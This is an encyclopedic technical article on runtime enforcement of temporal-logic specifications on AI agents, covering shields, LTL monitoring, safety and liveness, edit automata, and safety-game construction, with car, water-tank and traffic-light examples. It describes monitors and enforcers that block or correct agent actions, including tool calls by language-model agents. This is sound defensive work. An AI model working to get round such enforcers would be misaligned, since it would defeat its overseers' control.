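# Runtime enforcement of temporal-logic specifications on AI systems

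## What does runtime enforcement do, and what does it need?

Runtime enforcement keeps a system within a formal specification by intervening as it runs. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually an agent, a program that repeatedly chooses actions, such as a learned driving policy, a robot controller, or a language model that calls software tools. A separate component between the agent and its environment, called the enforcer, checks each action before it takes effect and changes or blocks any that would break the specification. The specification is most often a formula of temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about the order of events.

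Runtime enforcement predates its use on learning systems. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) credits the foundations to the computer scientists Schneider and Rinard. Schneider's enforcer halts a program as soon as it recognises a forbidden sequence of actions, which is reasonable for software but not for a car at speed. Later work on hardware corrected wrong outputs instead of halting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied that approach to learning agents, using an enforcer, called a "shield", computed from a specification and a model of the environment. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026), a shield filters the actions of an agent in an F-16 engine simulation so that airspeed stays within a set band during the last seconds of each manoeuvre.

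### The loop of agent, enforcer and environment

Without an enforcer, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. An enforcer can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield works out which actions are allowed in the current state and gives the agent only those to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice, passes it on if it is safe, and substitutes a safe action if it is not. Pre-shielding requires an agent that can accept a restricted list of actions, but post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

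Either way, only allowed actions reach the environment, regardless of how the agent chose them. The enforcer should prevent every violation (soundness) and leave acceptable behaviour unchanged (transparency).

Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, an initial state, actions, a function P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function that assigns a reward to each such transition. A policy maps states to actions. Training searches for a policy that maximises the expected return, Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At the start the agent has neither the probabilities nor the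 rewards, so it has to explore, and some of the actions it tries will be harmful.

### Verification, monitoring and penalties

An alternative to runtime enforcement is to prove the agent safe before it runs. Model checking does this for conventional systems by examining every execution of a model of the system for violations of the specification. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain in their survey, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that this suits learning agents badly because their behaviour is not known in advance and is often random. Enforcement treats the agent as a black box and instead requires a proof about the enforcer, which is usually much simpler than the agent. However, the enforcer has to stay in place for as long as the agent acts, both during and after training.

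Monitoring also takes place at runtime, but a monitor only reports violations. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, describe its task as deciding whether one observed sequence belongs to the set of valid ones. This is easier than model checking because it deals with a single execution, and it needs no model of the system. A prompt report may be all that the operator of a server wants, but reporting a car crash as it happens does not prevent it. Könighofer and colleagues find a related weakness in much of the older enforcement literature, where the enforcer steps in only when the observed sequence is about to violate the specification, which can be too late in a physical system.

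A third option leaves the loop unchanged and subtracts reward for each violation. The agent then has to commit violations to learn from them, and even after training, other rewards can outweigh the penalty. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a small comparison in which an agent steers a delivery drone through a grid while a second drone tries to hit it. With penalties alone, the agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward to the shielded agent, but it collided many times while learning. The shielded agent never collided and finished learning in a fraction of the time. The task somewhat favored the shield, since avoiding the other drone was the hard part and the shield handled that.

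### Traces and temporal logic

A trace is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one run. To apply logic to a trace, we represent each step by the set of atomic propositions (basic statements such as "crash" or "brake") that are true at that step. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It combines atomic propositions using the usual *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *implies* (→), and adds operators for time.

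| Formula | Reading | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next φ | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at step i and at every later step |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at step i or at some later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step k ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i to k − 1 |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. Three short examples:

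- **G ¬crash**: the car never crashes.
- **G(warning → X brake)**: whenever a warning appears, the car brakes at the next step.
- **¬move U clear**: the car does not move until the road is clear.

The last formula is stricter than its English version, because U also requires that the road does become clear at some point.

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but anything that watches a running system has seen only a finite prefix. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. The verdict is true if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. With ¬move U clear, the verdict is inconclusive while the car stands still and the road is blocked. It becomes true when the road clears, or false if the car moves first. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that no continuation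 can change a true or false verdict.

### From a formula to an automaton

Formula progression avoids rereading the whole history at every step by rewriting the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. With the formula G(warning → X brake), the obligation stays the same after a step without a warning and becomes brake ∧ G(warning → X brake) after a step with one. If the car then fails to brake, the obligation becomes *false*. If it brakes, the obligation returns to one of the two earlier forms, depending on whether there is a new warning. No other obligation can arise, so a finite automaton with three states, one for each obligation, can follow a trace of any length.

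*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) contains a machine-checked proof that progression gives the correct three-valued verdict on every finite prefix. The result depends on recognising when the remaining formula is true or false whatever happens next, and simplifying its parts separately can miss this. For example, (X a) ∨ (X ¬a) is always true, but simplifying each half on its own does not reveal it. Repeated rewriting can also make a formula grow exponentially. Simplifying at each step usually keeps the formula manageable, but not always.

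Bauer and colleagues build the automaton in advance. They translate the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that accept or reject infinite sequences. In each automaton, they mark the states from which an accepting continuation still exists. A prefix has violated the formula once it can no longer lead to a marked state in the formula's automaton, and has permanently satisfied it once it can no longer lead to a marked state in the negation's automaton. They then combine the two automata and remove redundant states to get a single deterministic machine, which has exactly one next state for each input. For a formula of the same form as ¬move U clear, this machine has three states, one per verdict.

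In the worst case, the machine's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. But on a standard collection of specification patterns from software engineering, almost all the machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

Shields generally use a simpler form, the safety automaton, which divides its states into safe and unsafe ones. A trace satisfies the specification if the automaton visits only safe states while reading it. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines the automaton so that no transition leads from an unsafe state back to a safe one, which makes a violation permanent. The only record of the past that the enforcer needs to store is the automaton's current state.

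### Safety and liveness

Not every formula fits into a safety automaton. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the distinction its standard form:

- A property is a **safety property** if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Something bad has happened, at an identifiable step, and nothing later can repair it.
- A property is a **liveness property** if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. It is never too late for the good thing to happen.

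G ¬crash and G(warning → X brake) are safety properties. "The car eventually arrives", F arrived, is a liveness property. So is G(request → F response), one of the formulas classified in *Formal Specification*, a set of lecture slides (Tripakis, 2019). Adding a deadline makes arrival a safety property, because "the car arrives within 30 steps" is violated once 30 steps pass without an arrival.

The formula ¬move U clear combines the safety property that the car does not move before the road is clear with the liveness property that the road eventually clears. The formula itself is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

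The difference between safety and liveness matters to an enforcer because a safety property is violated at a definite step, which gives the enforcer a deadline for preventing the violation. A car that has been parked for a year has still not violated the liveness property F arrived, because it could arrive later, so the enforcer has no particular moment to intervene. The parked car also satisfies the safety property G ¬crash. A safety specification alone therefore doesn't require the agent to accomplish anything, and most shields rely on the agent's own objective for that.

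### What an enforcer takes as input

An enforcer needs the specification, usually as an automaton, and the current state, which includes both the relevant part of the environment and the automaton's record of the past. In most physical settings, it also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions.

The water tank example in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper shows what the model contributes. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inlet valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and leaves at 0 to 1 litre per second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit follows from the flow rates and is not stated in the specification. It is needed because the valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds, in which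 up to 6 litres can enter with none leaving.

The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect overflow. In this example, the agent's task is to save energy on the tank's heater, but the model doesn't include the heater. The model also doesn't need exact probabilities. It can be coarse as long as it is conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. Any extra behavior makes the shield stricter than necessary, but the guarantee no longer holds if the model misses something that can happen.

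How an enforcer uses these inputs depends on whether the states and actions are discrete or continuous. An action space, the set of actions open to the agent, is discrete if the agent picks from a list, such as brake, hold and accelerate. It is continuous if an action is one or more real numbers, such as a steering angle. States are classified the same way, but a system's states and actions need not be of the same type. The tank has a continuous water level and a valve with two settings. A computer's scheduler might observe only the number of waiting jobs, which is discrete, and set the processor's speed anywhere within a range.

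If there are only a few possible actions, an enforcer can test each one, and if there are also finitely many states, it can store the results in a table. Actions in a continuous range can't be tested one by one, so the enforcer has to describe the allowed ones mathematically, for instance with an inequality. Könighofer and colleagues note that for systems with continuous dynamics, no algorithm can in general compute an enforcer that blocks actions only when necessary.

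### A car approaching a wall

A small example lets us compare techniques on the same problem. A car is d cells from a wall, where d is a whole number, and travels at speed v, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the agent changes v by −1, 0 or +1, keeping v within those limits, and the car then moves v cells towards the wall. It crashes if d falls to 0 or below. The specification is G(d > 0), a safety property, and both states and actions are discrete. In a continuous version, distance, speed and acceleration are real numbers.

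Suppose d = 5 and v = 2. If the agent accelerates, v rises to 3 and the car moves three cells, to d = 2. It has not crashed, and the trace so far satisfies the specification. But even if the car brakes fully at the next step, v falls only to 2, and the car moves two cells to d = 0.

The enforcer has to reject the acceleration at d = 5, when holding the speed would still leave the car room to stop. If it checked only the next state, it would allow the acceleration, and one step later every action would end in the wall. It must therefore use the model to distinguish states from which the car can still avoid the wall from states like d = 2 and v = 3, where the car has not crashed yet but no action can prevent a crash.

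## Which specifications can be enforced at all?

Which specifications can be enforced depends on what the enforcer may do with the agent's actions. An enforcer that can only stop the agent can guarantee safety properties but no others. If it can also hold actions back and release them later, it can guarantee some liveness properties too. But a robot's actions can't be delayed, so an enforcer for a physical system has to correct each one immediately and allow for whatever the environment might do next.

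### Soundness and transparency in symbols

Let σ be the sequence of actions that the agent attempts and E(σ) the sequence that the enforcer lets through, and let σ ⊨ φ mean that σ satisfies the specification φ. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, set two conditions for every σ, finite or infinite:

- **Soundness:** E(σ) ⊨ φ.
- **Transparency:** if σ ⊨ φ, then E(σ) = σ.

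Each condition is easy to meet without the other. An enforcer that blocks everything is sound as long as doing nothing satisfies φ, and an enforcer that passes everything is transparent. Some systems do not need strict equality, so Ligatti and colleagues also study a version in which the output only has to be equivalent to the input, under a definition of equivalence specific to each system.

These conditions don't specify how much of a sequence σ that violates φ the enforcer should output. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) requires the longest prefix of σ that satisfies φ.

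### Enforcers that can only halt

Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems are halting enforcers of the kind that Schneider analysed in *Enforceable Security Policies*.

Such an enforcer observes one run at a time, so it can't enforce a policy that compares runs. For example, whether a program leaks a password depends on whether a different password would have changed its output. The program might also stop at any moment, so the enforcer has to reject a partial run that violates the policy, even if a later step would have made the run comply. It must also reject every violating run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any policy within these limits is a safety property.

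To specify such policies, Schneider introduced security automata, which are closely related to the safety automata described earlier. His example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that accepts every step, and reading a file moves it to a second state that has no transition for sending. The enforcer runs the automaton alongside the program and terminates the program if it attempts a step that has no transition from the current state.

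In another of his examples, the only thing a seller may do after a customer pays is deliver the service. A halting enforcer can block any other step, but the seller can still stop working and keep the money. "Every paid service is eventually delivered" is a liveness property, and terminating the seller's program would not help the customer.

Some safety properties also can't be enforced. A rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, like any deadline, but terminating the program doesn't keep the ten seconds from running out. The enforcer has to control whatever would complete the violation, and it can observe the passage of time but not control it. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program prevents the violation. Ligatti and colleagues add one degenerate case, the property that no sequence satisfies, for which an enforcer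 has no valid output.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues study enforcers called edit automata, which can suppress an action the agent attempts and insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can delay an action until it is known to be harmless by suppressing it and inserting it later. Databases similarly make a transaction's changes visible only once the transaction is complete.

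Take the specification "every transfer is followed by a log entry", or G(transfer → F log). A finite sequence satisfies it if a log entry comes somewhere after the last transfer. The enforcer holds back each transfer until the log entry arrives:

| The agent attempts | The enforcer releases | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| read | read | nothing |
| transfer | nothing | transfer |
| read | nothing | transfer, read |
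| log | transfer, read, log | nothing |

The second read is harmless, but the enforcer has to hold it because releasing it early would reorder the actions. If the log entry never arrives, the output remains "read", which satisfies the specification. The enforcer is therefore sound, and it is transparent because it leaves sequences that satisfy the specification unchanged.

The enforcer guarantees that the bank never receives a transfer without a log entry, but it can't make the agent write one. The enforcer could insert the entry itself directly after the transfer, which would also be sound. But if the agent was about to write its own, the log would then contain two entries, and the enforcer would have changed a valid run.

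Holding back works for what Ligatti and colleagues call **infinite renewal properties**. A property φ is an infinite renewal property if an infinite sequence satisfies φ exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. In symbols, for every infinite σ,

σ ⊨ φ ⇔ for every finite prefix σ′ of σ, there is a finite prefix τ of σ that extends σ′ and satisfies φ.

The enforcer releases its buffered actions whenever the sequence so far satisfies φ. If φ is a renewal property, this happens infinitely often in a valid infinite run, so the enforcer eventually releases every action. In an invalid infinite run it happens only finitely many times, and the output ends after the last release.

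The definition rules out two kinds of failure. If a valid run had only finitely many valid prefixes, the enforcer would hold back everything after the last one forever and fail to be transparent. If an invalid run had infinitely many, the enforcer would eventually release all of it and fail to be sound. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every computable renewal property that the empty sequence satisfies. They can enforce other properties only in unusual cases, where the enforcer can work out that a single valid continuation remains and produce it itself.

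Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything eventually performs an audit". But a small change to a specification can take it out of the class. Suppose each transfer needs its own log entry, and the agent always starts the next transfer before logging the previous one:

transfer 1, transfer 2, log 1, transfer 3, log 2, transfer 4, log 3, …

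Suppose an agent always starts a new transfer before logging the previous one. Every transfer is eventually logged, so the infinite run is valid. But at each step after the first transfer, at least one log entry is missing, so an enforcer that withholds transfers until all of them are logged never releases any. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point with programs that open and close several resources. One remedy is to forbid a new transfer until the agent has logged the last one, but this rejects some runs that satisfied the original specification.

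### Which temporal properties this covers

Falcone and colleagues start from the requirements on the output rather than from a particular kind of enforcer. They use a classification that defines properties by a condition on finite prefixes and groups them by how many prefixes of an infinite trace must meet it.

| Class | Prefixes that must meet the condition | Example | Enforceable by holding back? |
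|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | G ¬crash | yes |
| Guarantee | at least one | F audit | yes |
| Response | infinitely many | G(transfer → F log) | yes |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | F G in_lane | only if it is also a response property |

They show that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties, which include all safety and guarantee properties and their Boolean combinations. The limit arises because an enforcer must output the longest valid prefix of an invalid run, and an infinite run that violates a persistence property may not have one.

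The formula F G in_lane means "from some point on, the car stays in its lane". If a car drifts in and out of its lane forever, every prefix that ends with the car in its lane counts as valid so far, so there is no longest valid prefix. To decide whether to release the latest actions, the enforcer would have to know whether the car will ever drift out again. LTL can express persistence properties like this one, so some LTL formulas are unenforceable even with an unlimited buffer.

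Response properties are close to infinite renewal properties, except that Falcone and colleagues don't require the empty sequence to satisfy the property. For F audit, their enforcer outputs nothing until the audit happens, even though the empty output doesn't yet satisfy the formula.

They also show how to build the enforcer from an automaton for the property. In each state, the enforcer performs one of four operations:

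- **Store** the action if the trace currently violates the property but could still satisfy it.
- **Dump** the buffer and the new action into the output if the trace currently satisfies the property.
- **Halt** the program if no continuation can satisfy the property.
- Switch **off** if every continuation satisfies it.

The transfer example needs only two states. The enforcer stores while a log entry is outstanding and dumps otherwise.

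Memory limits enforcement in practice because the buffer grows until the log entry arrives. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the regular properties, where a regular property is one that a finite automaton can recognise.

*Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* also cites a result by Pinisetty and Tripakis on combining several enforcers. The combination enforces all the specifications if they are safety properties, but this does not hold for regular properties in general.

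### Actions that can't wait

An enforcer can hold back an action only if nothing outside depends on it in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply. No reply will come until the email has gone out, and by then the enforcer can't take the email back. The same problem arises in the transfer example if the log entry must include the bank's confirmation number. The agent can't write the entry while the enforcer is holding the transfer, so both wait forever.

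Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for language-model agents, an enforcer that must allow or block each irreversible tool call before it runs can enforce only safety policies. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't retract a payment, and blocking the payment would disrupt a run in which the confirmation was about to follow. The tool-call monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) accordingly blocks only permanent violations and leaves unmet obligations pending.

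Motor commands are even harder, because the machine keeps moving while the enforcer waits. Suppose the car from the previous section is at d = 5 with v = 2, and the enforcer holds back an acceleration until it has seen the next action. The car moves to d = 3, as if the agent had chosen to hold its speed. If the enforcer now releases the acceleration, v rises to 3 and the car hits the wall.

Halting the agent doesn't help either, because a car that receives no further commands continues at speed 2 and crashes three steps later. Some command takes effect at every step, even if it is only "no change", so the enforcer can only choose which one.

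### Correcting inputs and outputs at once

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) defines enforcement for programs that run in steps, reading inputs from the environment and immediately computing outputs. The enforcer can change the inputs before the program reads them and the outputs before they reach the environment.

A trace σ is now a sequence of pairs (x, y), each consisting of one step's inputs x and outputs y. For safety properties, the enforcer E has to meet five conditions:

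| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | E(σ) ⊨ φ | The corrected trace satisfies the specification. |
| Monotonicity | if σ is a prefix of σ′, then E(σ) is a prefix of E(σ′) | The enforcer can't take back what it has released. |
| Instantaneity | length of E(σ) = length of σ | It can't delay, drop or add steps. |
| Transparency | if E(σ)·(x, y) ⊨ φ, then E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x, y) | It leaves a step alone if that step is acceptable after the corrected trace so far. |
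| Causality | E(σ·(x, y)) = E(σ)·(x′, y′), with x′ chosen before y′ | It corrects the inputs first, then the program's response to them. |

Instantaneity rules out buffering. The transparency condition also differs from that of Ligatti and colleagues, which places no limits on the enforcer once the agent's own sequence has violated φ. Here, the enforcer must go back to leaving the agent alone after each correction. This suits a learning agent, which may need many corrections in one run.

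In their example, a program has inputs A and B and an output R. The specification forbids B in the same step as A or R. If both inputs arrive together, the enforcer can pass on A alone, B alone or neither. If it passes on B and the program's response includes R, the enforcer removes R.

Changing an input changes only what the program perceives. This can correct an impossible sensor reading, but if a pedestrian has stepped into the road, deleting the pedestrian from the input makes a collision more likely. To guarantee something about the physical world, an enforcer has to be able to change the program's outputs.

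An enforcer that must respond at every step can also reach a dead end, where every available response violates the specification, as with the car at d = 2 and v = 3. A halting enforcer for software can avoid the violation by ending the run there, but an enforcer for a car has to look ahead to avoid reaching the dead end.

Predictive enforcement uses knowledge of the program to decide whether an action must be held back. If the enforcer knows that the program always writes a log entry after a transfer, it need not hold the transfer back. Ray credits Pinisetty and co-authors with a 2017 method of this kind that acts before the trace is complete and without buffering. The guarantee depends on the prediction being correct. This approach suits learning agents poorly because their behaviour changes as they learn, so enforcers for such agents usually rely on knowledge of the environment instead.

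### From traces to games

Looking ahead raises the problem of who decides what happens next. Suppose the wall is replaced with the back of a truck that may roll one cell towards the car, once, after any step. The car is at d = 2 with v = 2. It can stay safe only by braking, which brings it to d = 1 with v = 1, and then braking again to stop. This works if the truck stays put, but if the truck rolls after the first braking step, d falls to 0.

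A three-valued monitor still returns "inconclusive" at d = 2, because at least one continuation avoids a crash. But that continuation depends on the truck, which the agent doesn't control. The enforcer should have made the car brake one cell earlier. At d = 3 and v = 2, braking takes the car to d = 2, and it can still stop in time if the truck rolls.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner, in *Monitoring Realizability*, build this distinction into the verdict. They separate the outputs, which the system chooses, from the inputs, which the environment chooses, and replace the inconclusive verdict with two others:

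- **Violation:** no continuation satisfies the specification.
- **Unrealizable:** some continuation satisfies it, but the environment can force a violation.
- **Realizable:** some continuation violates it, but the system can ensure that the specification holds.
- **Fulfilled:** every continuation satisfies it.

Their example is a car's ignition controller. It must charge a coil before each spark, it may start charging only in the step after an ignition request, and every request must eventually lead to a spark. Suppose a request arrives and the controller fails to charge the coil. The trace doesn't yet violate the specification, because the driver might send another request, which would let the controller charge the coil and produce the spark. But if no other request comes, the controller can never charge the coil. The verdict therefore changes from realizable to unrealizable as soon as the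 controller fails to charge the coil in time, whereas a three-valued monitor would stay inconclusive, possibly forever.

To compute these verdicts, Ehlers and Finkbeiner translate the formula into a deterministic automaton and treat it as a game between the system and the environment. In each round, the system picks its outputs, the environment picks its inputs, and the automaton moves to its next state. Each state has a number, and the system wins an infinite play if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A game with this rule is called a parity game, and it can represent liveness as well as safety. From every state, exactly one player has a winning strategy, a way of choosing moves that wins whatever the other player does. The system's winning region is the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy.

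Ehlers and Finkbeiner use the game for monitoring, but an enforcer can also use it to decide which actions to allow. For a safety property, the enforcer allows an action if every possible response by the environment keeps the play in the winning region. Every winning state has at least one such action, since otherwise the environment could force the play out of the region and win. An enforcer that starts in the winning region therefore always has an action it can allow. When there are finitely many states, computing the region means solving a safety game.

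An enforcer for liveness properties has to ensure progress as well as stay in the winning region, as shields for liveness do. Once the ignition controller has charged the coil, it can delay the spark for any length of time without leaving the region, but delaying it forever violates the specification.

An enforcer that must always supply an action may be unable to enforce two safety properties together, even if it can enforce each one alone. This differs from halting enforcers, which Schneider noted enforce all of their policies when used in tandem. Starting at d = 5 and v = 2, the original car has a winning strategy for avoiding the wall forever, G(d > 0), and another for moving forever if the wall is ignored, G(v ≥ 1). It has no winning strategy for the conjunction, so the enforcer needs a single game for the whole specification.

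Computing the four verdicts takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case. No method can avoid this, because the verdict before the first step shows whether any system could satisfy the formula, and deciding that is just as hard. The game-based monitors are only slightly larger than the three-valued monitors of Bauer and colleagues.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner also distinguish violations that the environment can force in finitely many steps from those it can force only over an infinite execution. If a flight controller's specification becomes unrealizable, a pilot might make an emergency landing in the first case, but continue the flight and report the fault afterwards in the second.

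The main objection to the game view is that it treats the environment as an opponent. Könighofer and colleagues point out that real environments behave only in certain ways, so for most monitored systems it hardly matters whether the environment could force a violation. They consider games suitable where the environment's capabilities are known. If the truck could roll any distance at any time, the car would have no winning strategy from any state, and the enforcer could guarantee nothing. Limiting the truck to one cell gives the car a winning region.

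## How is an enforcer built for finitely many states and actions?

When a system has finitely many states and actions, a program can compute the winning region exactly by working backwards from the violations. The resulting shield lists, for each state, the actions that keep the system inside the region. Designers usually compute the whole shield before the agent starts. For large systems, computing only the parts the agent is about to need can take less work.

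### From the specification to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues construct an enforcer starting from two automata, one for the specification and one for the environment. Both read an observation and an action at each step. The specification's automaton enters an error state when the trace violates the specification, and the environment's automaton does so when it reads something the environment can't do, such as a tank filling up while its valve is closed.

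Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification's automaton with a state of the environment's automaton. The agent picks an action, the environment responds with an observation, and both automata move. The agent loses if the specification's automaton reaches its error state. If the environment's automaton reaches its error state first, the observations have contradicted the model, and the construction counts this as a win for the agent because a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model.

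For the water tank, the specification's automaton has six states, which record the valve's setting and how recently it changed. The model has 100 states, one for each litre of water. The game therefore has 6 × 100 states, plus one for violations and one for contradictions, or 602 in total.

For the car approaching the wall, the automaton that checks G(d > 0) only has to record whether the car has crashed. If the car starts at most 10 cells from the wall, the game has 41 states, one for each of the 40 combinations of distance and speed and one for a crash.

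### Solving the game backwards

Call a state losing if the environment can force a violation from it, whatever the agent does. The unsafe states are losing from the start. The algorithm then repeatedly adds every state in which each action could lead to a state already known to be losing. Let T(s, a, e) be the state that follows s when the agent chooses action a and the environment responds with e. In symbols:

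- B₀ = the set of unsafe states
- Bᵢ₊₁ = Bᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, there is a response e with T(s, a, e) ∈ Bᵢ}

With finitely many states, the set must stop growing at some point, which mathematicians call a fixpoint. The states left over form the winning region W, and the shield allows the actions that are certain to stay in it:

Allowed(s) = {a : T(s, a, e) ∈ W for every response e}

In the original car example, the environment has only one response to each action. Writing states as (d, v), the algorithm finishes in three rounds:

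| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) | Even full braking takes the car into the wall at the next step. |
| 2 | (3, 3) | Braking leads to (1, 2), and holding the speed leads into the wall. |
| 3 | none | Every other state has an action that avoids the losing states. |

The braking distance gives the same answer. A car that brakes fully from speed v covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells, so it can stop in time exactly when d > v(v − 1)/2.

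At (5, 2), the shield forbids only accelerating, which leads to (2, 3). Holding the speed leads to (3, 2) and braking leads to (4, 1), both of which are in the winning region.

The computation takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game, because an efficient program needs to examine each transition at most once. The program processes each losing state once, crossing out every action that could lead to it. When a state has no actions left, it becomes losing too.

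### Why the shield is sound and maximally permissive

Soundness follows by induction. Every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the system in the region, whatever the environment does. Since the region contains no unsafe states, a system that starts inside it never violates the specification.

The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it forbids an action only if some response by the environment leads to a losing state, from which the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps. An enforcer that allowed such an action could not guarantee the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this for learning agents. For every forbidden action, they construct an MDP, consistent with both the model and the observations so far, in which taking the action leads to a violation with positive probability no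 matter what the agent does afterwards.

This proof measures permissiveness against the model, not against the real environment.

### The price of assuming the worst

Suppose the road may be slippery, and the environment can add one cell to any move at speed 1 or more. To be in the winning region, the car now needs a distance of at least 1, 3 and 6 at speeds 1, 2 and 3, compared with 1, 2 and 4 before. The number of losing states with d > 0 rises from four to seven.

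At (5, 2), the shield now allows only braking. If the car held its speed and slipped, it would reach (2, 2), and a second slip while braking would take it into the wall.

The next state depends only on the distance and the new speed, so a short table describes both shields. For each new speed, it gives the smallest distance at which each shield allows that speed.

| New speed | Distance needed on a dry road | Distance needed if the car may slip |
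|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |

The extra caution restricts the car even when it never slips. For example, suppose the car starts at rest at d = 10 and always moves at the highest speed the shield allows. With the dry-road shield, its distance from the wall goes 10, 9, 7, 4, 2, 1. With the slippery-road shield, it goes 10, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, and the car then stops for good. The car takes six steps instead of four to reach d = 2, and it can never reach d = 1. If its task were to park directly in front of the wall, the slippery-road shield would make the task impossible.

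The worst-case model doesn't include how often the car slips, so the shield is the same whether it slips at every other step or once a year. Shields that accept a small probability of violation can be less restrictive, but they give a weaker guarantee.

The water tank's shield is similarly cautious at low levels. It prevents the valve from closing when the level is between 3 and 4 litres, because the tank could run dry before the valve is allowed to open again, however unlikely that is.

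### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield and a post-shield can use the same winning region. A pre-shield outputs the whole set Allowed(s), so *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines it as a function from states to sets of actions. A post-shield also takes the agent's action as input and outputs a single action from the set. Both then update their record of the state using the action the environment received.

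At (5, 2) on the dry road, a pre-shield lets the agent choose between "brake" and "hold". If the agent tries to accelerate, a post-shield replaces that action with one of these two. The basic construction fixes an arbitrary replacement for each state in advance. Any allowed action preserves the guarantee, but braking would slow the car more than necessary.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user choose the action that replaces a blocked one. It can be the action with the lowest risk, the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value, or a fixed action known to be safe, such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first allowed one. If the agent ranks every action, this gives the same result as a pre-shield with an agent that picks its highest-ranked allowed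 action.

Neither kind has a safe action to offer when the system is outside the winning region, which can happen if it started there or if something missing from the model pushed it there. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then offers the actions with the lowest risk.

### The original shields for hardware

Shields were first designed for circuits. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) attaches a shield to a hardware design that is too complex to verify or whose source code is unavailable. The shield corrects the design's outputs, much like a post-shield, but also limits how long the corrections last.

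One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The two lights must never be green at once, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step between green on one road and green on the other.

Suppose the farm road has a green light and the faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield can keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. Either output satisfies the specification, but the choice affects the next step. If the controller then gives the highway a green light, a shield that kept the farm road green has to intervene again, whereas a shield that turned both lights red can let the output through.

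The shield also has to determine whether that next output is a new error. For example, switching the highway light to green is correct if the controller should have shown two red lights a step earlier, but wrong if it should have kept the farm road green. The shield designed by Bloem and colleagues tracks every state that the controller could have reached with a correct output, and counts a second error only if the next output is wrong from all of them.

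A shield is k-stabilizing if it deviates from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps after an error. If the design makes another error during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the specification but no longer limits its deviations. A synthesis program can find a small k by starting at k = 1 and increasing k until the resulting safety game has a winning strategy.

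For some specifications, no k works. Suppose a specification lets a design choose between two output patterns at the first step but requires it to follow that choice forever. If the design's first output fits neither pattern, the shield has to commit to one of them. The design may then follow the other pattern from the next step on, and the shield has to keep correcting it forever because of a single error.

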